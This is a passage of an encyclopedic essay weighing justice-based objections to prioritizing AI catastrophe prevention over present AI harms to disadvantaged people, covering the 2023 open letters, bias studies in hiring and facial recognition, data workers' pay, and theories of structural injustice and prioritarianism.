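# Justice-based objections to prioritizing AI tail risks over harms to disadvantaged groups

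## The dispute and its terms

Justice-based objections to prioritizing AI tail risks are arguments that governments, funders and researchers should not put preventing a possible AI catastrophe ahead of reducing the harm that AI systems already do to disadvantaged people. Most proponents are scholars of AI ethics and fairness. They argue that biased decisions, surveillance and badly paid data work fall mainly on people who are already badly off, so these harms have a claim on money and attention that a speculative catastrophe lacks. People who put catastrophe first reply, among other things, that a catastrophe would also hurt the poor and could prevent future generations, who have no say in the matter, from existing.

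Suppose a ministry has £10 million to spend on the risks of AI, and its officials disagree about how to divide it. Some want to audit the software that welfare offices use to pick out claimants for fraud investigation. The audits would check whether the software wrongly flags some groups more often than others, so that the ministry could correct it. Other officials want to fund research on preventing loss of control, in which highly capable AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them and nobody can stop them. The audits would almost certainly help some poor people within a year or two. The research might make no visible difference to anyone, or it might help to avert the worst event in history.

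### Tail risks and diffuse harms

A tail risk is an unlikely outcome that would cause very great harm. The name comes from the thin end, or tail, of a probability curve. In this dispute, the outcome is a global catastrophe that AI causes or enables, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

An existential catastrophe is narrower than a global one and means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, as *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) recounts. His definition covers the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it might not be an existential one, because the survivors might recover. A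 permanent worldwide dictatorship might count as existential even if everyone lived through it.

Tail risks can attract money because even a small chance of an enormous death toll means many expected deaths. If an event that would kill all eight billion people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the expected number of deaths is eight million. Research that cut that chance by a tenth would save 800,000 lives in expectation. The probability here is invented, and much of the dispute is about whether anyone can estimate the real one.

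Diffuse AI harms arise across many separate decisions and places, but they usually fall much more heavily on some people than on others. In a hypothetical country of ten million people, one million of them on benefits, welfare software wrongly stops 20,000 people's payments over five years. The errors occur in hundreds of offices, and none makes the news. They affect one in 500 people in the country, but one in 50 claimants. If half of those affected belong to a migrant minority with 100,000 claimants, then one in ten of that minority's claimants loses payments, compared with one in 90 of the other claimants. Extinction, by contrast, would be a single event that killed everyone.

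### The two research communities

Researchers who study harms from deployed systems usually call their field AI ethics, while those who study misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), misuse and loss of control usually call theirs AI safety. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology, and AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. It also notes that many people now in AI safety joined the field because they want to reduce existential risk.

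In their account, the communities differ in both beliefs and values. AI safety researchers generally think that if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that people cannot control. AI ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, since it aims to protect the interests of the greatest number, including future generations. They describe the ethics agenda as closer to prioritarian or egalitarian thinking, which favours helping those who carry most of society's burdens. The two disagreements are separate, since two officials could agree on the probability of catastrophe and still split the £10 million differently because one gives more weight to the poor.

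The labels "safety" and "ethics" are confusing because bias in law enforcement is a safety matter for a person who is wrongly arrested, and concern for future people is an ethical position. Some safety researchers nonetheless use "AI safety" as shorthand for work on existential risk, as *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* records. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) rejects that usage, arguing that AI safety includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and that people should assess every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. According to Bristow and colleagues, both groups doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policies.

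### The exchange of 2023

The dispute began before 2023 but reached newspapers and governments that year. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Its evidence that AI poses profound risks included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on very large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

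The four did not welcome the citation and responded on 31 March in a statement from Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but accused the Future of Life Institute of steering the debate towards hypothetical risks and addressing none of the ongoing harms. They named the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, synthetic media that reproduce "systems of oppression", and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that those with a say should include immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering the outputs of AI systems, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

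"None" was too strong, since the letter had raised concerns about propaganda and job losses and called for legal liability for harm from AI, but it did not mention data workers or discrimination. The institute partly addressed these omissions the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where it described discrimination, bias and damage to workers as "deeply concerning" and wrote that present and future dangers "are not mutually exclusive challenges".

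Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. In the preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduces in part, the organisers acknowledged a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) includes a sentence saying that it is crucial to address harms that people already feel.

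The philosopher and journalist Émile P. Torres replied on Twitter that day, in posts that HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) quotes in edited form. Torres argued that the elite cares about extinction because it would strike them too, whereas lesser risks that harm marginalized people "don't get signatures like this". On this view, marginalized groups lose along with everyone else if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any task) kills us all, but they also lose if the money goes to preventing that hypothetical outcome, because they go on being ignored. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made a related complaint in an interview that Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She thinks talk of existential risk implies that a threat counts as big enough only once it reaches the most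 privileged people.

These explanations of why powerful people worry about extinction may be right, but they do not show that the worry is misplaced. In the first alternative, Torres grants that marginalized people have a stake in preventing extinction if the danger is real.

Torres (2023) made a different argument in a longer essay of 11 June, *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, about what some signatories mean by "extinction". Torres and Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of movements ranging from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that positively affecting the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. On Torres's reading, adherents would not mourn the end of *Homo sapiens* so long as suitable successors, perhaps digital ones, took its place. Torres acknowledges that not every signatory thinks this way. The argument does not apply to signatories who simply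 do not want people to die, and it has little to do with who bears the harms of AI today.

The exchange reached the journal *Science* on 14 July, when Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, turned from the signatories' motives to how research priorities are set. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office. They observed that the United Kingdom had just put £100 million into a new Foundation Model Taskforce. AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. This is the ministry's choice on a larger scale, although the two facts do not establish that the new spending came at the expense of the old. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate,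 and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit "current and potential dangers" together. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that such an approach treats an AI system as one part of the wider social systems around it.

### The argument in four premises

The critics wrote short public replies, and none of them set out a complete argument. Put together, their claims come to this:

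1. Present AI harms fall mainly on people who are worse off.
2. Justice gives such harms extra weight, or a different standing from other harms.
3. An AI catastrophe is speculative, and it threatens everyone alike.
4. Work on present harms and work on catastrophe compete for scarce resources.

Therefore, present harms come first.

The claim about who bears present harms is a factual claim about how those harms are distributed, not about their total, so it could be true even if AI did more good than harm overall.

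Most of the objection's moral force comes from the claim about justice, which has two versions. The first gives extra weight to the poor. An official who accepts it might count £1,000 for a poor claimant as worth three times as much as £1,000 for an average citizen, but a big enough benefit to other people could still outweigh it. The second gives the claimant's loss a different standing, because the state took money to which the claimant had a right. The state therefore owes the money back and may not keep it merely because it has found a better use for it.

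The claim about catastrophe also has two parts, and either could be true without the other. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues defend the part about probability. They argue that AI systems depend on people for energy, chips and raw materials, so a rogue system would have reason to dispense with humanity only in a fully automated economy, and that people could intervene at each step towards one. They compare the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If an outcome is treated as infinitely bad, any probability above zero is enough to justify giving it priority. They were writing about systems of GPT-4's generation, and anyone who relies on their argument now has to test it against much more capable systems.

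The other part, that catastrophe threatens everyone alike, supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to, because a danger does not become smaller when everyone shares it. If the claim is true, it implies only that preventing catastrophe does nothing *special* for disadvantaged people, so the extra weight or standing that justice gives their losses would not favour prevention over other causes.

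To support the claim that the two causes compete, Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and that academics' time and public attention are also limited. The Future of Life Institute denied that the causes conflict. In the ministry's case they must compete, because the sum is fixed. Whether AI policy at large works the same way has to be settled by evidence, and where it does not, nobody has to rank the two causes.

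### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Present harms come first" can mean several things. Suppose a ministry has so far given £2 million of its £10 million to welfare audits and £8 million to research on control.

On the mildest reading, present harms deserve more than they get, so the ministry should increase the £2 million, perhaps only to £3 million, and may still spend most of its budget on preventing catastrophe. Jecker and colleagues come close to this position. They want fairness towards historically disadvantaged groups built into the transition to a society that relies on AI, and they propose a "wide-angle lens", which means taking existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns. Many AI safety researchers could accept this much and would then argue about the amounts.

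A more demanding reading gives present harms the larger share, which means more than £5 million. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) took roughly this view in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the extinction statement. They wrote that existing systems already cause "much more concentrated harm", that people can reduce it now, and that such risks "should be our priority". They thought extreme future risks should be part of the conversation without dominating it. This judgement about relative urgency could change, because they reasoned from the belief that runaway AI was still some way off.

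On the strongest reading, present harms always come first, so the ministry may not spend a pound on control research while another audit could still prevent an injustice. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The DAIR statement comes closest to this reading. It says the focus "should not be imaginary 'powerful digital minds'" but the exploitative practices of the companies that claim to build them. But anyone who believes a danger is imaginary already has a reason to spend nothing on it, whatever their theory of justice. For justice alone to support the strongest reading, present harms would have to come first even if the ministry's own scientists put the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty.

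## Structural injustice and the record of AI harms

Much of the best-known evidence for the claim that present AI harms fall mainly on people who are worse off comes from systems that companies and governments were using before 2023. Newer studies may have strengthened or weakened the claim. Critics also call these harms "structural", a claim about how the harms arise that could matter even where they turn out to be modest.

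### The early studies

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), still the best-known study of biased AI, tested how accurately three commercial programs classified faces as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says the study prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test for such differences. Privacy SOS reports that in NIST's 2019 tests, the rate of false positives, in which a program wrongly matches photographs of two different people, was often 10 to 100 times higher for Black and Asian faces than for white faces, depending on the program.

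Bias can also enter through the choice of what to predict, as Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019. US hospitals were using an algorithm to pick patients for extra care, and it ranked them by the predicted cost of their treatment. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients looked healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients picked automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

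In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. For some years it used a risk-scoring program that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Many families went deep into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The software was only part of the cause, because officials also reclaimed whole allowances over small paperwork mistakes.

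The early evidence about labour came largely from journalists. In January 2023, *Time* reported that Kenyan workers were taking home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which OpenAI needed to train a filter for ChatGPT. Their employer was Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm.

Most of the victims in these cases belonged to groups that were already worse off, but the harms varied enormously in severity. The Dutch errors ruined families, while a program that misjudges the sex of someone in a photograph may do that person no harm.

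### Language models in hiring

Economists test employers for racial discrimination by sending them pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on fourteen language models. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real US job postings, gave one candidate in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one, and asked each model whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview.

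The gap comes from the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the White candidate alone got the interview in 953 pairs and the Black candidate alone in 443. The difference is 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. This is slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found in real hiring at 108 large US companies.

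Of the thirteen models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results disappear under a stricter statistical test. Most of the newer models also favoured women over men. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suspect that the shift comes from changes in how companies train models after the initial training, and they regard bias in either direction as unfair.

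The wording of a job advert can also affect the scores, so these results do not settle the matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes tests of six models that anyone can download and run. When adverts used "agentic" language, which stresses drive and independence, the models gave women lower recommendation scores, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every comparison goes the same way. Adverts with coded hints that outsiders were unwelcome lowered the scores of non-White candidates much more, with effect sizes between 0.65 and 0.76. But the main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's group, and few real applicants state their race on a CV. The tests therefore show that the models can discriminate, but not how often employers' systems do so.

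Neither study covers age or disability, which are central to the most important court case in this area. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its recruiting platform. One rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, and he began to suspect that no human had read his application. He and the other plaintiffs allege that the software relies on "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment, which can count against disabled people even if the software does not use disability as a factor. According to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed on 22 June 2026.

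The ruling did not decide the merits of the case, as lawyers note in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday denies all the claims. Its spokesperson told ITPro (*'The claims in the suit are false'*) that its tools look only at job qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

The bias that researchers measured against Black applicants and women in the 2023 model has shrunk or reversed in newer models under the standard name test. Critics who cite hiring software as a present harm to disadvantaged people would do better to focus on disabled and older applicants, though the evidence for harm to these groups is so far mostly allegations.

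### Facial recognition in policing and migration control

British police can compare a picture of a suspect, for instance from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the search software, and NPL (2025) assessed its accuracy and its "equitability", meaning how its performance varied between demographic groups.

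If the suspect's photograph was in the database, the software found it in more than 99% of searches. The groups differed in how often the software returned at least one wrong person when the suspect was not in the database. According to figures that the AI Incident Database quotes, at one of the lower settings this happened in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women.

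Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024, according to official documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold, the similarity score that a photograph must reach before the software returns it. This greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council soon reversed the change. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only about a year later, a delay its deputy commissioner called "disappointing" in the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Ministers had known since October 2024, according to the government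 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

The Home Office replies that no match leads to action until a trained operator and an investigating officer have looked at it. Inspectors who examined the practice in 2026 found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. A match is not legal evidence of identity, but about a third of officers in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Thames Valley Police admitted to Alvi Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, but denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had compared the images themselves.

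Nobody knows how many people the British bias has harmed. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match. The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the bias had led to any wrongful arrests. Poor records are part of the reason. The campaign group Big Brother Watch highlights the inspectors' finding that forces do not log how they use the technology, so a person can become a suspect without any record of why. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026. This is a minimum, because a false match becomes known only if someone discovers it and makes it public.

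Elsewhere, errors have become rarer. The Metropolitan Police also scans faces in the street and compares them with a watchlist. In 2024–25 this produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false, according to POST, the research office of the UK Parliament. In The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, researchers argue that the systems now used in Britain are no longer less accurate for non-white faces. They cite the 99% success rate from the national database, but that figure doesn't measure false matches, which is where the laboratory found the bias. The software's manufacturer, Cognitec, says it has greatly reduced the bias in later versions. The police were still using version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9, so some of the harm continued after a partial remedy was on sale. The Home Office has bought a different program to replace it, which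 it says can run without significant differences between groups.

A system that recognises a group *better* can also burden it more. Cambridge University researchers tested Essex Police's street cameras with 188 volunteers. The cameras correctly recognised Black people on the watchlist 14.2 percentage points more often than white people, according to ZDNet Korea's *영국 경찰, 인종 편향 논란에 '실시간 안면 인식' 사용 일시 중단*. A Black offender would therefore be more likely to be caught than a white offender who had done the same thing. A separate test by the National Physical Laboratory found a gap in the same direction that was not statistically significant, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The force stopped using the cameras while it dealt with the risks.

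Detroit has reduced the harm from police facial recognition mainly by using it less. After three wrongful arrests, all of Black people, the city agreed to tighter rules in a 2024 legal settlement. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that searches fell from 100 in 2023 to nine in 2025. All nine concerned Black males, so even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, any mistake that year would have affected a Black man or boy.

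The evidence about migration control is much thinner. The British government used an algorithm to sort visa applications by risk, partly based on nationality, and withdrew it in 2020 after campaigners took the government to court. Police can also search passport and immigration databases for a face, but the laboratory tested the software behind the police database and gave no error rate for those searches. Such errors may harm migrants more than citizens, because migrants can lose the right to stay in the country and often struggle to challenge a decision. This possibility is worth investigating, but it remains unproven without figures for how often the errors happen.

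### The pay of data workers

Data workers label the images, text and recordings that companies use to train AI. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reported that Kenyan workers were still underpaid in March 2026. A former Sama employee who goes by Kamau told Diario de León, in *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta*, that he earned 32,154 Kenyan shillings a month plus a bonus of 2,173, together a little under €250 before tax. If he worked forty hours a week, he earned about €1.40 an hour, or roughly $1.60, which is within the range that *Time* had reported three years earlier for take-home pay. This is only one man's wage, but it gives no sign that pay has risen.

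Kamau lost even that job in April 2026, when Sama dismissed 1,108 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract for them to review video from its camera glasses. Meta said Sama had not met its standards. Workers interviewed for *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) thought the real reason was a Swedish newspaper investigation that had revealed how intimate some of the footage was.

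Kamau's case also complicates the word "harm", because Sama made him better off than he had been. Before Sama hired him, he earned about 7,000 shillings a month as a security guard, a fifth of his later pay, and he says the new job let him move into a home of his own. Someone who calls his treatment unjust must compare his pay with a fair share of what his work was worth, or with what a much richer client could easily have afforded, rather than with his earlier life. Philosophers generally accept that exploitation can benefit its victim and still be wrong. Here the complaint would be that Meta and Sama gained from the fact that he had nowhere better to go.

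Few people have a full view of the data-labelling industry. Arends reports that the Dutch research centre SOMO counted almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling, and found that five of the largest technology firms alone used at least 30 intermediaries. Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, spent years labelling street scenes for self-driving cars. She told the interviewer in *Versteckte Kosten von KI* that she had assumed the pictures came from the United States until she visited Berlin and recognised its yellow buses. The World Bank estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers, a wider group that includes many data workers. Because the number of data workers is so uncertain, nobody can say with confidence what a typical one earns.

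The record shows that some AI harms fall heavily on disadvantaged people. Data work pays people in poor countries very little, and the British police software falsely matched Black and Asian people far more often than others. But each study examines only one harm, and many were designed to look for harm to disadvantaged groups. They therefore cannot establish the premise that AI harms as a whole, including fraud, accidents and lost jobs, fall mainly on people who are worse off.

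### Sandy and the meaning of "structural"

In *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, the philosopher Iris Marion Young explained structural injustice through the example of a woman she called Sandy. Sandy is a single mother of two who works in a shop in a suburban mall. She has to leave her rented flat because a developer has bought the building and plans to convert it. Flats near her job cost too much, and the bus from cheaper districts takes hours, so she spends much of her savings on a car. She finds a small flat a long drive from work, but the landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, which she does not have. She and her children now face homelessness.

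Young thinks Sandy suffers an injustice even though nobody in the story has treated her unfairly. The developer has a right to renovate his building, and landlords have a right to ask for a deposit, as most do. Her reason is that together these decisions put many people in danger of losing their homes. In her account, an injustice is structural when social processes put a large group of people under a constant threat of domination or deprivation while widening the opportunities of others. Sandy's position is therefore already unjust while she is still looking for a flat, even if the harm has not happened yet.

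Sandy would have suffered individual discrimination if a landlord had turned her away because she was a single mother, and she could name the person who wronged her. If the city had banned cheap flats to keep poor families out, she would have been wronged by an unjust policy and could demand its repeal. Neither response would help in her actual situation, which is a case of structural injustice. The three kinds of injustice can occur together, and a discriminatory policy can leave behind a structure that outlasts it, as when districts stay poor long after the law that segregated them is gone.

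Some of the most famous AI scandals are not purely structural by Young's standard. The Dutch tax authority chose to treat foreign nationality as a warning sign, and British police chiefs chose to return to a threshold they knew was biased. Identifiable people could have changed both policies. The position of Kenyan data workers fits Young's account better. Each client looks for a low price, each contractor bids for the work, and workers accept because the alternatives are worse, so wages can stay low even if every firm obeys the law.

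Some researchers who study algorithms use the term differently. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) defines structural injustice as a departure from the ideal distribution of benefits and harms, which researchers can look for by comparing social groups. This definition makes structural injustice easier to measure but does not explain how the departure came about. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024), which is closer to Young, starts from the puzzle of why inequality persists in hiring, lending and housing even though discrimination there is illegal. It argues that a chain of causes can produce injustice without anyone being to blame at any particular point.

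The cause of a pattern can matter even when a prediction based on it is accurate. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares a camera system that sends police to a crime in progress with a program that predicts crime from past records. Both may send more officers to the same poor district. The camera detects a crime that is happening, whatever made the district poor. The records are useful as evidence only because past injustice shaped where crime occurs, and the paper argues that this makes the prediction less fair. Comparing only how many people each system affects would not reveal this difference.

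### From training data to loss of recourse

Suppose a warehouse clerk called Ruth stops work for two years because of illness and then applies for jobs. Her case is based on the allegation about employment gaps in the Workday lawsuit.

Recruiters prefer people with unbroken careers, some because they think a gap shows a lack of commitment and others because they are in a hurry. Years later, a software company trains a screening program on records of whom they hired. The records contain no column for disability, but the program learns that applicants with gaps rarely got the job and gives them lower scores. The programmers did not intend this, and a test that swapped Black and White names would not detect it.

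A hundred employers then buy the program. Each has thousands of applicants and too few staff to read every form, so it rejects anyone who scores below a cut-off. The program puts Ruth below every cut-off, so she has no chance of an interview. If a hundred recruiters had judged her separately, each with a one-in-twenty chance of interviewing her, she would have had a 99.4% chance of getting at least one interview. No employer can see that she has been rejected everywhere, because each knows only that it has turned down one clerk.

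After a year of rejections, her employment gap has grown from two years to three, so her score falls further. If the company retrains the program on recent decisions, her rejections become part of the evidence against the next applicant with a gap. The injustice then no longer depends on the original recruiters' prejudice, and it can continue even if they have all retired.

When Ruth complains, the employer says it relied on the software, and the software company says its customers make the decisions. She has never seen her score and cannot prove what lowered it. A lawsuit might force both companies to reveal more, and US law allows claims about unequal effects without proof that anyone meant to discriminate. But a lawsuit can take longer than someone who needs wages next month can wait. Mobley sued in February 2023, and in June 2026 the court was still deciding which claims could go ahead.

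Correcting the program so that it ignores gaps would help Ruth get an interview, but it would not tell her why earlier employers had refused her or help the next person harmed by a different proxy. *Beyond “Fairness”* (2021) reports this complaint from sociologists and others who study technology, who say that researchers adjust models and datasets but leave alone the institutions that made the groups unequal. To address it, the ministry would spend some of the audit money on a right to an explanation and a quick appeal, as well as on better error rates.

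### Responsibility without blame

If nobody wronged Sandy, it is hard to say who owes her anything. Young argued that everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change them. She called this the social connection model and contrasted it with liability, under which wrongdoers are held accountable for what they did. The responsibility Young described concerns what people should do next, and they can usually fulfil it only by acting together, for example through a campaign or a change in the law.

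Young suggested that a person's share of responsibility depends on how much power they have over the process, how much they gain from it, how much interest they have in changing it, and how easily they can join with others to do so. On this view, Meta has more responsibility for a data worker's pay than an ordinary user of its glasses does, because Meta chooses its contractors and can set terms. The workers also have some responsibility, since they have the strongest interest in change. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers in Kenya are now demanding accountability for their working conditions. According to Radio Generation, the Kenyan government has proposed that AI companies and outsourcing firms meet local standards of care for workers' safety and wellbeing. Such a rule would cover every firm in the country, so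 employers who treat workers well would not lose contracts to local competitors who treat them worse, although clients could still move to another country.

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that responsibility cannot be only forward-looking. If Meta ought to improve conditions this year and does nothing, it deserves blame for that next year. The objection seems right, and it makes Young's theory more demanding. By December 2025 the police chiefs had known for more than a year that their system was biased, so they could hardly say they had merely inherited it.

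On Young's account, the ministry has a reason to act on present harms whether or not it caused them. But that reason is not enough to decide how to divide £10 million. Officials take part in many unjust processes, and they would still need to know which does the most damage and where their money would change most.

### Crary's charge against longtermism

In her spring 2023 essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary argues that people who put catastrophe first are badly placed to see unjust structures at all. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each pound or hour. Longtermists usually compare actions by their effects on well-being, and they try to be impartial, as if judging from no particular place or time. This lets them weigh a poor person today against someone who may live a million years from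 now.

Crary thinks people who adopt this detached standpoint cannot see injustice. She argues that understanding what is wrong with racial oppression requires knowing its history and how present institutions keep it going, and a sum of well-being includes neither. Effective altruists therefore favour projects that work within the existing economy, such as medical aid, and neglect movements that want to change it. Longtermists add trillions of possible future people to the calculation, which makes present suffering look even smaller. Crary also believes that rich donors like the theory because they can accept it without having to examine where their wealth came from.

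Her main example is climate change, which is already killing and displacing people, most of them from racialised and Indigenous groups made vulnerable by a long history of injustice. She criticises the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill for asking whether climate change could cause extinction, and for ranking it below misaligned AI and engineered pathogens because it probably could not. She suspects that misaligned AI appeals to longtermists partly because it seems like a problem they could tackle with the tools they already have.

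Some effective altruists answer that their method allows them to evaluate social movements, and that they could fund one if it did the most good. Crary considers this hopeless as long as they keep the detached standpoint. This claim is too strong, because Gao and colleagues exposed discrimination with a thoroughly detached method, changing a name and counting the answers. A calculation can also reveal Ruth's problem if someone thinks to count all hundred employers together. The calculation cannot supply that idea, which is more likely to come from people who know how such systems treat them. It would be fairer to say that longtermists tend to overlook structures, a claim about their habits that one could check against their grants.

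The charge also applies to fewer people than it may seem to. An official who fears that AI could kill people alive today need not count future generations at all. Crary's criticism of longtermist arithmetic doesn't address that official's reasons, although her question about who pays for the research would still apply.

### Severity and shared causes

Knowing that a harm has a structural cause does not tell anyone how bad it is. A tenant who loses her home in an accidental fire is as homeless as Sandy would be. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published by the Security Industry Association on behalf of companies that sell such systems, argues that a large ratio between two error rates can hide how low both rates are. In one example from NIST, the false match rate was ten times higher for Black women than for white men, but it was still only 0.1%. The association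 has an obvious interest in making this point, and even a low error rate can produce many false matches when a search compares one face with millions of others, but the reasoning is sound. Anyone who ranks wrongful matches above other harms has to say how many people they affect and what happens to those people afterwards.

A structural cause can still indicate that a harm is severe. It tends to affect the same people repeatedly, so someone like Ruth loses a hundred interviews where an unlucky applicant loses one. It also tends to persist. If a structure wrongly deprives 1,000 people of their benefits every year, ending it could spare 10,000 people over a decade, whereas compensating this year's victims would help only 1,000. These are reasons to expect more total harm, and anyone who compares totals can take them into account. But the objection needs a further argument, about priority to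 the worse off, to give a poor person's loss any *extra* weight.

Crary also writes that longtermism suits the same economic arrangements that have brought the world "to the brink" of catastrophe. If she is right, bias and catastrophe may have common causes, including the concentration of power over AI in a few companies. The British police database is a small-scale example of how this could work. Officials learned of a dangerous defect and introduced a safeguard, then withdrew it because it reduced the output they wanted. The data regulator was not told for about a year. A company that discovered a serious flaw in a powerful AI system shortly before launch might face a similar temptation.

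If present harms and catastrophic risks have the same causes, then work on present harms may also lower the risk of catastrophe. That would give people who fear catastrophe a reason to support the work, but it would not support the critics' claim that present harms should come first. Even a society without any structural injustice could build a machine that it did not know how to control. Problems with the same causes may also need different remedies. A law that required developers to report known defects to an independent inspector, who could stop them from switching off a safeguard, might help with both problems. But better software for the police database would not prevent a loss of control, and neither would higher wages in Nairobi, however much the workers deserve them.

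## Giving priority to the worse off

The usual argument for giving a poor person's loss extra weight comes from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being and weighs each person's equally, already has a reason to give £1,000 to a claimant who cannot pay her rent rather than to a banker, since the money will improve her life more. A prioritarian would favour the claimant even if both stood to gain the same amount of well-being.

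### The prioritarian formula

Many prioritarians judge how well off people are by their lives as a whole, so a rich man having a bad week does not count as badly off. If u₁ is the first person's lifetime well-being, u₂ the second's, and so on, the value of an outcome is

W = f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)

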